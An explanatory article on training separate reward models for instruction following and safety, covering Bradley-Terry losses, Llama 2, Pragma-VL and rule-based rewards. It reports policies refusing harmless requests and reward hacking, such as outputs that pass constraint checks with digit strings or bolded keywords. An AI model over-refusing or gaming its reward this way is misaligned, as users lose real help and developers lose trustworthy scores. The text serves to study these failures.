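# Separate reward models for instruction following and for safe content in text, image and audio generation

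## What do an instruction-following reward and a safety reward each measure?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, video or sound from a prompt. They first learn to imitate a large amount of existing material, but that alone does not make them do what users ask. For example, a language model that has only learned to continue web pages may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train the model further, using a score that approximates human judgement.

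A reward model takes an output, usually with its prompt, and returns a numerical score. Developers train a generative model, called the policy, to earn high scores. "Policy" here is a reinforcement learning term and doesn't mean a set of rules. One policy can learn from several reward models at once, each scoring a different quality. An instruction-following reward scores how fully and accurately the output follows the prompt. A safety reward scores how free the output is of content that is harmful or offensive under the developer's content policy, the written rules on what the model may produce.

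### Learning a score from comparisons

The most common kind of reward model learns from comparisons, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). An annotator sees two outputs for the same prompt and marks which is better on a named criterion, such as safety. The two outputs and the label form a preference pair. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected pairs quickly by asking annotators to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives six to 36 pairs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

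The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new last layer. Instead of predicting the next word, it outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and output y. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a predicted chance that people prefer output y⁺ to output y⁻:

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

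Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs, with y⁺ standing for the output that the annotator chose:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the chosen output scores one point more than its rival. Then σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69. A gap of one point in the wrong direction gives 27% and a loss of 1.31. Because large gaps in the wrong direction add so much loss, the gaps stay small wherever annotators disagree, which happens often. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators differed from one another on more than a quarter of comparisons.

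The formula uses only the difference between two outputs' scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt. This is a serious limitation for safety, because the scores rank one output as safer than another without showing whether either is safe. Some developers therefore use a cost model, whose zero point separates safe outputs from unsafe ones.

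Reward models can also learn from absolute ratings. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*) asked annotators to rate single images from 1 to 5 and trained a reward model to predict the ratings. They compared it with a reward model trained on pairs of images from the same pool of generators, and found that the rating-based model led to better texture and fewer visual flaws when used to train the image generator Qwen-Image-2.0. Their evidence is side-by-side pictures, which do not show how large or reliable the advantage is.

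### Training the policy on the score

With a reward model in hand, training runs as a loop. Developers feed the policy a prompt, the policy generates one or more outputs, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop moves on to the next prompt. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, so enough of this pressure produces reward hacking, in which the score rises and the quality it should measure does not. Developers hold the policy back by subtracting a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The quantity to maximise is

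average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the policy and the starting model give every output the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the starting model made unlikely. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set it at 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for their larger ones in *Llama 2*, the report on a family of Meta language models. At 0.01, the penalty for an output ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model is 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.02 points of reward.

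Many image, video and audio generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such an image generator in the same loop. They treated each noise-removing step as an action of the policy, added some randomness to the steps so that one prompt yields different images, and gave the reward only for the finished image. They note that other researchers have trained text-to-speech generators with the same family of algorithms.

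The image experiments also show the effect of the drift penalty. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to get the number, colour and position of objects right. Its score on that task rose from 0.63 to 0.95 with or without the penalty. Its score on an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 4.01 with the penalty and to 2.77 without it, so the task score alone would not have revealed the damage. When the reward was a general measure of human preference, quality held up without the penalty, but different random starting points gave nearly identical pictures.

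InstructGPT and Llama 2 are no longer current products. Leading developers now put a model through many rounds of training, using automatic checks of correctness alongside learned scores. Most implementations of the method still include the drift penalty, according to the November 2026 version of Lambert's book.

### Instruction following and helpfulness

Helpfulness is broader than instruction following because it also covers whether a response is correct, informative and useful to the person asking. If a user asks for the names of the three moons of Mars, a reply that gives three names follows the instruction, but a helpful reply explains that Mars has two, Phobos and Deimos. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar distinction, writing that a helpful model should follow instructions and also infer what the user wants when the prompt does not state it. Their annotators rated each response's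 overall quality and separately recorded whether it failed to follow the instruction, whether it met any constraint in the instruction and whether it made up facts.

Much of the research on text uses a helpfulness reward that does not isolate instruction following. Touvron and colleagues, for instance, define helpfulness as how well responses fulfil users' requests and provide the information they asked for, which does not separate instruction following from helpfulness. Findings about such a reward apply only partly to instruction following.

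An instruction-following reward can also measure too little. Some requirements, such as a word limit, are easy for a small program to check, and several benchmarks measure instruction following only by such checks. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, show what these checks miss. They gave the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that it answered well. Three judge models, which are general models prompted to grade outputs, gave the answer an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the researchers added the requirement that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which received full credit from the checking program but 2.00 from the judges.

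Across five set-ups with small models, Yoon and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on such checks alone raised the rate of satisfied constraints from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the average grade for answering the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96. A string of five digits does not do what the prompt asked, so an instruction-following reward has to score the request and its constraints together.

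How much weight to give meeting a constraint and how much to give general quality is an open choice. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, reports no obvious answer to whether a poor response that meets a constraint is better than a good one that misses it. It avoids the problem by drawing all the responses to a prompt from one model, so that general quality stays roughly level, and by dropping the harshest constraints, such as a rule that each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

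For images, video and audio, instruction following usually means prompt fidelity, or how well the output matches the prompt. Many papers call this "alignment", a word with a much wider meaning elsewhere in AI research. The alignment reward of Xu and colleagues is lower when an image omits or contradicts something in the prompt. It does not measure beauty, which has a separate reward. They also use rewards for portraits, for following editing instructions and for keeping a face recognisable, but none for safety.

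### Safety under a stated content policy

Harm is harder to judge than fidelity because it depends on how people use an output. Ouyang and colleagues first asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about use. A toxic paragraph, for example, does harm in a public chatbot but may be useful to someone building a toxicity detector. The researchers replaced the question with narrower yes-or-no ones, such as whether the response contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used 14 categories of harm and counted an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them.

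A safety score therefore has meaning only in relation to the list of rules it is based on. A cruel poem about someone's weight might pass a rule against denigrating protected classes but would break a rule against bullying. The score also doesn't measure whether the output is useful, since neither a refusal nor an irrelevant remark about the weather breaks a rule.

### One request, four outputs

A user might ask for an eight-line poem mocking a colleague's weight. The request could also be for a caricature or a voice clip. The table lists four possible outputs, each with an instruction-following score, h, and a safety score, s, under a content policy that forbids demeaning people for their bodies. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, so the rule that a one-point gap means 73% does not apply to them.

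| Output | What it is | h | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A demeaning poem about the colleague's weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | A teasing poem with no insults about the body | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D | A polite text that ignores the request | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The demeaning poem (A) is harmful because it delivers almost everything the user asked for. The teasing poem (B) keeps the verse and the mockery but drops the subject of weight, which lowers its h. The refusal (C) gives the user nothing. The polite text (D) is a piece of writing, but not the one the user requested. How the developer combines the two scores determines which of the four responses the training favours.

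Real training data include similar cases. In an example from Touvron and colleagues (2023), an annotator wrote both a prompt in which the user asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast of themselves and the reply that the model should learn to give. The reply declines and suggests constructive feedback, much like output C. Lambert reports that such refusals have since become less prominent as developers settled on a narrower set of harms.

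The safety score s can't be inferred from the instruction-following score h, or h from s. In the table, s never rises when h does because this user wants something harmful, so doing as the user says is harmful. If the user had asked for eight lines to celebrate the colleague's retirement, a faithful poem could earn an h of 0.9, like the demeaning poem, and an s of 1.0, like the refusal. Both scores can also be low for the original request. A single crude insult about the colleague's weight, which is neither a poem nor eight lines long, might earn an h of 0.2, the same as the polite text, with an s of only 0.1.

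Annotated data support this, although the two teams that collected them asked about helpfulness rather than strict instruction following. Dai and colleagues had annotators rank each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and separately label each answer safe or unsafe, so both answers in a pair could be safe or both unsafe. Among the safety comparisons that Touvron and colleagues collected, both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In those 82% of pairs, the two responses had the same safety label, however much they differed in helpfulness. In the remaining 18%, the annotator preferred a safe response to an unsafe one. The team excluded all pairs in which the annotator preferred the unsafe response, so the figures cannot show how often helpfulness and safety conflicted.

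## Why train two reward models instead of one?

A developer could ask annotators which of two responses is better overall and train one reward model on their answers. But judgements of helpfulness and safety often conflict, so a reward model that has learned only one of them can rank two responses in the wrong order on the other.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured this effect in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful response. For the safety data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The researchers then treated that response as the worse one in training.

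The team trained reward models of different sizes on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of safety comparisons from none to all. Models trained only on helpfulness scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing on safety pairs, as did models trained only on safety on helpfulness pairs. A score below chance means the model has learned a pattern that leads it to prefer the wrong response. If a user asks for a robbery plan, for example, the more detailed plan is both more helpful and more harmful.

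The same experiments also show that one model can learn both judgements. Reward models trained on a mixture did well on both kinds of pair, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Increasing the weight on safety comparisons tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed model may first identify the kind of request and then apply the matching standard. Mixing did push the model's predicted probabilities slightly too close to 50%.

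Anthropic went on to train its assistant with a single mixed reward model, and early versions were badly unbalanced. They gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers attribute this to refusals being easy to learn and hard to improve on when responses are compared only on harmfulness. The labels made the problem worse because crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful response, so the data included examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. The team partly fixed the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without adding a second reward model.

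### Llama 2's two reward models

In 2023, Touvron and colleagues cited this tension as their reason for training two reward models for Llama 2. Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Under the safety guidelines, they focused on adversarial prompts, which are written to draw out a harmful reply. They also labelled the responses to these prompts as safe or unsafe, which produced the three groups of pairs described earlier.

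Both reward models learned from a mix of helpfulness and safety comparisons. The safety model's data was 90% safety comparisons, from Meta and Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The team found that this 10% especially improved accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe. Such pairs make up almost half of the safety data, and a model can't rank them just by telling safe from unsafe. The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from Meta's safety comparisons and from public datasets.

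The table shows how often each model picked the response that annotators preferred. "Clear" pairs are those in which annotators called their choice "significantly better".

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model | Specialist's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% | 1.7 |
| Meta safety, clear | 94.3% | 89.9% | 4.4 |
| Anthropic safety | 74.7% | 71.0% | 3.7 |
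| Meta helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% | 7.0 |
| Meta helpfulness, clear | 80.7% for the helpfulness model, 64.6% for the safety model | | 16.1 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% | 16.6 |

Each model did better on its own kind of pair, but specialising helped only a little on safety and more on helpfulness. On clear helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model scored 80.7% and the safety model 64.6%. On clear safety pairs, the safety model scored 94.3% and the helpfulness model 89.9%. The overall averages understate the safety model's advantage because they include many pairs whose responses annotators could hardly tell apart.

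Touvron and colleagues suggest that a single model would have a harder task, because it would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as rank the responses. Their results do not test this, because they report no model trained for both purposes on the pooled data. The closest is the helpfulness model, which was trained on both kinds of comparison. It came within 1.7 points of the safety model on Meta's safety pairs and scored higher than it on helpfulness. The safety model's weakness on helpfulness may reflect how few helpfulness comparisons it was trained on.

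Later developers have also used two reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one reward model trained on responses ranked for helpfulness and another trained on responses ranked for harmlessness. The policy's training included 66,000 questions for the helpfulness model and 12,000 for the harmlessness model.

### Practical reasons for separation

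Separate questions are easier for annotators. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and also pick the least harmful response, which led to errors in the data. Like Dai and colleagues' data, the video dataset SafeSora collects the two labels separately. Annotators still disagree when the questions are separate. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

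Separate models are also easier to update. If a developer decides to allow mild teasing about someone's appearance, they can relabel the safety data and retrain only the safety model, because what counts as following an instruction has not changed. The two models can also differ in size and in who labels their data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the helpfulness model is built on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, while the safety model is built on an 8-billion-parameter version and trained on labels from expert annotators.

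A safety model may not always need retraining when the policy changes. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a safety model that scores a response against written guidelines and was trained on guidelines of varying strictness. It ranked responses by severity more accurately than the models it was compared with. But the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result does not show how well the model would handle a policy written in a very different way.

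Separate scores also make trade-offs visible. In the earlier example of a poem mocking a colleague's weight, averaging the two scores gives 0.50 for the demeaning poem and 0.55 for the bare refusal, which hides that the poem is harmful and the refusal is unhelpful. A developer who sees both scores can tell whether a policy is becoming more harmful or less useful. The policy may still receive a single number, since the developer has to combine the scores somehow. Llama 2, for instance, uses a rule to choose between them.

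### Separate labels, heads and models

These reasons do not all require two models. A developer can separate instruction following from safety at three stages:

| What is separate | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Annotators judge each quality separately, but one model may learn from all the answers | Bai and colleagues |
| Heads | One network reads the prompt and output, and small final layers, called heads, each produce a score | Pragma-VL, described below |
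| Models | Each score comes from its own network | Touvron and colleagues |

In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of building a shared reward model for text answers to questions about images. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each answer from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and choose how much weight each rating should have for that question. A bare refusal gets −1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Its overall score is −1 if the question is harmless, because only helpfulness counts, and 0 if the question asks for something clearly dangerous, because only harmlessness counts. The researchers later adjusted the weights to reflect disagreement between repeated ratings.

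They tested three designs on the same underlying model:

- **Single head:** the model predicts only the overall score.
- **Sequential heads:** the model first learns the two separate scores, and a small additional network then learns to combine them.
- **Parallel heads:** the model learns the two separate scores and the overall score at the same time.

On pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least two points, the single head picked the better answer 79.1% of the time, the sequential design 85.5% and the parallel design 96.3%.

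The differences were greater when Wen and colleagues used each design to train a policy. They had GPT-4o compare the trained policy's answers with those of other models, on a scale where the starting model scores 50%. On one benchmark, the policy trained with parallel heads scored 62.65% for helpfulness and 67.91% for harmlessness. The policy trained with a single head scored 13.94% and 29.08%, because it had learned to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate questions. On a separate test, the rate of successful attacks still fell from 48.75% to 37.30%, so a developer tracking only that rate would have thought training was going well.

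This is good evidence against training on one blended score, but weaker evidence for sharing a network. The single head learned only from the overall score, while the parallel model also learned from the two separate ratings, so the additional labels may explain much of the gain. The sequential design was also at a disadvantage because its final network received only the two scores. Without the question, it could not tell whether a refusal scored −1 and 0 was a response to a harmless question or a dangerous one. GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the resulting policies, which may have favoured policies that matched its preferences.

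Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for parallel heads based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Learning from three scores provides more information than learning from one, which reduces the expected error. They also cite earlier theoretical work in which training heads jointly works better than training them independently, but they did not test their design against two separate models.

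Separate heads can also help within safety. *ENCORE* (2025) gives each safety rule its own head and reports that such models generally beat single-head models on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a test set for reward models. With an 8-billion-parameter model, weighting all heads equally gave 85.5% accuracy, compared with 76.4% when relying on single rules.

### One judge for several criteria

Sharing can go further, with one judge model comparing outputs on every criterion and giving a single verdict. In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge for text, images, video and audio. It compares two responses on fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety, explains each comparison, and names the better response. Two other AI models supplied the training labels, and the researchers discarded pairs where the two disagreed about the winner.

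The 7-billion-parameter judge, which writes out its reasons, averaged 71.8% accuracy across four benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for a version trained without the explanations. Training across media also helped, but less. A smaller judge scored 65.1% on audio after training on images, video and audio, compared with 63.8% after training on audio alone. The audio test used synthetic speech made from Anthropic's written prompts, so it lacks the noise and variety of real recordings.

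These results support using one reward model for several media more than using one for several criteria. Kong and colleagues did not compare their judge with one that scores safety separately, and they do not report its accuracy on safety alone. Their training data consist of written answers about images, video and audio, and judging whether a generated picture or sound is harmful may be a different task. Because the judge only compares two responses, its output does not show whether the better one is safe enough.

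Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, trained a judge that also compares generated images and videos. Under the instructions in the paper's supplement, if the prompt is harmless, the judge should first consider how faithfully the output matches it, and only then other qualities, including harmlessness. If the prompt is harmful, the judge should consider safety first. This lets one model apply different priorities to different requests, much as Bai and colleagues thought their mixed reward model might be doing.

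The approach depends on the judge detecting harmful prompts. When a harmless prompt produces a harmful image, the judge can still prefer that image, because the instructions then put fidelity ahead of safety. The verdict is only "A" or "B", so a developer cannot track fidelity and safety separately during training.

The 8-billion-parameter judge chose correctly on 96.4% of safety pairs in a benchmark of answers about images. Two simpler reward models trained on the same image and video data scored 84.3% and 88.6%. Wang and colleagues used the same instructions for all three models, so the safety-first rule can't explain the difference. The judge mainly differed in having additional training, including on 400,000 text comparisons. Wang and colleagues did not test the judge without the rule.

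### Which kind of separation the evidence favours

The evidence is strongest for labeling the two qualities separately. Bai and colleagues showed that a model trained on one quality can learn to misjudge the other, and that a single model can learn both when it has data on each. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that giving each score its own output head is also better than training on one blended score, although their experiment does not isolate the effect of the heads from that of the labels.

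There is much less evidence that the scores need separate models. To test this, researchers would have to train two full models and one two-headed model on the same labels, then compare both their accuracy and the policies they produce. None of the studies above did this, so for now the choice is mostly practical. A two-headed model takes less compute to run because one network processes each output once. With two models, a developer can retrain the safety model without changing the instruction-following score. With a shared network, retraining for a new content policy can shift both scores unless the developer freezes the shared layers, and freezing them limits how much the safety head can learn.

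## How are instruction following and safety scored in text?

To score instruction following in text, developers mainly use programs that check constraints, checklists that a judge model answers item by item, and models trained on human preferences. These methods differ in how they handle a request for, say, exactly eight lines celebrating a colleague's retirement in a warm tone, with no mention of the colleague's age.

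### Programs that check constraints

To check the length, a program splits the response at its line breaks, ignores blank lines, and returns 1 if eight lines remain and 0 otherwise. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but eight lines about the weather would also score 1. A similar program could search for the word "age", but it would miss a line about grey hair, and no simple program can detect whether the tone is warm.

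IFEval, a widely used test from 2023, has 25 constraint templates, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and a short program checks each one. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to these templates. Many scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. The researchers built IFBench, a test with 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from the first half of 2025, scored below 50% on it. IFBench has since become a standard measure. According to Yoon and colleagues, the evaluation service Artificial Analysis assesses instruction following only by IFBench's constraint checks.

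The same programs can supply a training reward, such as the share of a prompt's constraints that the response meets. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with such a reward. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to everyday requests with a reference model's. One training prompt combined a maths problem about the price of flowers with constraints on length, keywords and highlighting. The trained model repeated the required keywords in bold and never addressed the problem.

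Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why this happens. For a request x, constraints c and response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + a constant

The term log p(c | y, x) is high when the response meets the constraints, which is roughly what a checking program measures. The term log p(y | x) is high when the response is a likely answer to the request, without regard to the constraints. The program doesn't measure this second term, so training can reduce it without lowering the program's score.

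Their remedy, CALIF, estimates the missing term with the starting model, the version from before training. It averages the log-probability that this model assigns to each piece of the response, given the request without the constraints. Rewarding high values directly failed because repeated phrases are easy to predict and so score well. CALIF therefore sets a range for each prompt, from the value for the starting model's answer to the request with the constraints up to the value for its answer to the request alone. A response inside the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the range keeps the program's score, and one above it gets zero.

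In the five set-ups described earlier, CALIF prevented the fall in average quality, with a grade of 4.59 instead of 2.96. However, it raised the share of constraints met by less, to a final rate of 34.64% instead of 44.93%. CALIF also did better on instructions that programs can't check. On three tests graded by rubric, its models beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 of 45 for models trained on checks alone.

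### Checklists and rubrics

A checklist turns the request into yes-or-no questions, and a judge model answers each one. For the retirement poem, the questions might be:

- Is the poem about the colleague's retirement?
- Does it have exactly eight lines?
- Is the tone warm?
- Does it avoid mentioning age?

An affectionate eight-line poem about the weather meets three of the four requirements and scores 0.75, whereas the line-counting program gave it full marks. A rubric works the same way, often with a weight for each item.

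Judge models make fewer mistakes when they answer specific questions than when they give an overall grade. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives the example of translating "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, a judge gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct translation and to a response full of fragments from several languages. With a checklist, the same judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the other response 0.

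The developer must also decide whether to give partial credit. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an expert's seven-question rubric for a request to recommend hikes in the Ozarks. One response met six of the seven requirements but put the trail names only in bold, when the user also wanted italics and underlining. That response would score 0.86 with partial credit and 0 under an all-or-nothing rule.

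He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick separately with an all-or-nothing reward and with partial credit. The share of test prompts on which it met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1% with the all-or-nothing reward, and to 53.6% with partial credit. The test gives no partial credit, which may have favoured the stricter rule. But on conversations in which instructions carry over from earlier turns, the model scored higher with partial credit (64.4%) than with the all-or-nothing reward (56.4%).

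Experts can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so developers have a model write most of them. Researchers disagree about whether that model should be given sample responses as well as the prompt. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, a large model wrote checklists for 130,000 real user requests. Training worked better when the large model was first given several responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The trained policy met all constraints on 75.3% of prompts in the FollowBench test, compared with 72.8% when the checklists came from the request alone. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, argue that criteria drawn from sample responses are biased towards those samples. Their model writes its rubric from the instruction alone. On average, it predicted human preferences better than rubric models that compare pairs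 of responses, most clearly on instruction following. The two results come from different models and tests, so they don't settle whether sample responses help.

A checklist still misses any quality it leaves out. The one for the retirement poem would not penalise clumsy rhymes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap after training a model on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but the same kind of judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

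### Learned preference scores

A reward model trained on preference pairs gives each response a single score. This score can reflect rhythm, wit and other qualities that are hard to list. But if annotators usually prefer polished writing, the model may score a polished nine-line poem above a plain eight-line one even when the prompt asked for eight lines, and the reason can't be determined from the score alone.

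*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such models detect differences in instruction following alone. It collected several responses to each of 842 instructions, and human annotators recorded which constraints each response met. One response counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. As in *RewardBench 2*, all responses to an instruction came from the same language model.

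The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Without ties, a value of 0.2 means 60% of pairs are in the right order. Every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2. The best judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609, or about 80% of pairs in the right order, and people scored 0.755, or about 88%.

### How the methods compare as training rewards

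*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* compares several scores as training signals for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers used each score to choose the better of two responses and trained the model on the resulting preference pairs. The table shows the results on FollowBench, InFoBench and AlpacaEval. InFoBench also breaks instructions into separate requirements, while AlpacaEval tests general conversation.

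| Training signal | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 37.6 |
| Judge model without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 28.8 |
| Judge model and programs with a checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only signal that improved all three scores. It was best on both tests of detailed instructions, while the Skywork reward model was much better on general conversation. On IFEval, the checklist raised the strict score only from 72.5% to 72.6%. The judge graded each item 25 times and averaged the results, which took about four days on eight high-end processors.

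Combining programs with a judge model also works better than using either alone. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used programs to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a judge model to check everything else, such as style. They trained a version of Tülu 3 that started at 68.4% on IFEval and 63% on CFBench, which covers many kinds of constraint. Training on the programs alone raised IFEval to 74.7% but lowered CFBench to 59%. The programs could not check about 78% of the constraints in the training data, so most constraints did not affect this reward. Using a judge model for every constraint gave 81.7% on IFEval and 70% on CFBench, and the combination gave 84.5% and 72%. The judge's ability also mattered, as IFEval fell to 76.9% when the researchers replaced their reasoning model with a larger model that doesn't reason step by step.

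Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned preference score to their checking programs. If a response earned credit from the programs, they added 1 when the reward model scored it above 7 and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. The score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general quality, had dropped to 21.3 with the programs alone but was 31.6 with the combined reward. However, the combined reward lost most of the improvement on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints. That score rose from 25.5 before training to only 30, compared with 44.6 for the programs alone.

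These comparisons are more informative than a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs. The Skywork model was more accurate than the checklist on RewardBench's reasoning pairs (98.1% versus 88.5%) and on its harder chat pairs, but it was a worse training signal for detailed instructions. Liu and Wang also report that higher preference accuracy does not necessarily produce a better policy.

### Why programs cannot check safety

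A method that scores instruction following well can score safety poorly. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the checklist method chose the right response only 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. This is probably because the checklist comes from the request, so if the request is harmful, a harmful response may satisfy every item.

A safety program that rejects any response containing a listed insult would miss some harmful responses and reject some harmless ones. Given the earlier request to mock a colleague's weight, it would pass a joke about office chairs begging for mercy, which contains no listed insult. If the list included "fat", the program would also reject a recipe that mentions fat.

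Whether text is harmful depends on its context, so a program can't judge it by searching for words alone. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives an example policy that allows a story in which the main character dies by suicide, but not advice on methods. The policy also allows a dictionary's note on the history of a slur, but not hateful use of the same word.

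Unlike a line count, the right safety judgment also depends on the developer's policy. Harms also differ in severity, but a yes-or-no check for forbidden content returns the same result for a mild insult and for working bomb instructions. A classifier's probability does not solve this, because even a trivial breach can score 0.99 if the classifier is nearly certain that the text breaks a rule.

### Learned safety preferences, toxicity classifiers and policy graders

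Safety models trained on annotators' judgements, such as the cost model in *Safe RLHF*, can take context into account, but they also learn the annotators' habits. When Mu and colleagues had annotators rank answers to messages about self-harm, some preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere.

Mu and colleagues' first reward model trained on human safety labels led the policy to refuse every harmless request in their test, even though safety data made up only 1% of all the comparisons. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the safety data came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers fixed the problem by adding refusals of harmless prompts as examples of bad answers.

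A toxicity classifier is trained on texts that people labelled as toxic or acceptable, and it returns the probability that a new text is toxic. A developer can use one minus that probability as a reward. This is quick and works for open abuse, such as a poem full of slurs. But the classifier may give a low toxicity score to polite instructions for making a weapon and a high one to a history lesson that quotes a slur. Moderation models and guardrail classifiers cover more kinds of harm, such as criminal advice and self-harm, and some also take the user's request as input.

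A policy grader is a judge model that reads the developer's written rules along with the request and the response. Developers can change what it scores by editing the rules, but vague rules leave too much to the judge. Mu and colleagues make this criticism of Constitutional AI, a 2022 Anthropic method in which a model follows broad principles such as choosing the less harmful response. They also observed that language models were less accurate when rating a response against the whole of a long, detailed policy than when answering a narrow question, such as whether the response contains an apology.

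The choice of scorer can change the result considerably. Mu and colleagues took 790 real user prompts that their moderation model had flagged as unsafe, and collected five answers to each from a policy trained only to be helpful. The share of answers rated free of unsafe content was 69.3% with their own policy grader, 73.7% with the moderation model, and 85.7% with Llama Guard 2, a guardrail classifier from Meta. The tools define harm differently, so the gap does not show which one is wrong.

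### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues' method divides a safety policy into narrow questions and learns how much weight to give each answer. The policy first assigns every request one of three response types. Requests for criminal advice call for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Messages about suicidal intent call for a soft refusal, which is more sympathetic. Harmless requests call for a full answer.

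The researchers then wrote 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the response. Examples are that it contains an apology, that it judges the user, or that it includes disallowed content. A language model acts as grader and answers "yes" or "no" to each, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number, φ, between 0 and 1. The researchers also combined these probabilities into five broader classes, from ideal to disallowed. Each response type uses 18 to 23 of these numbers, and each number has a weight, w. The policy trains on the sum of the weighted numbers and an ordinary helpfulness reward:

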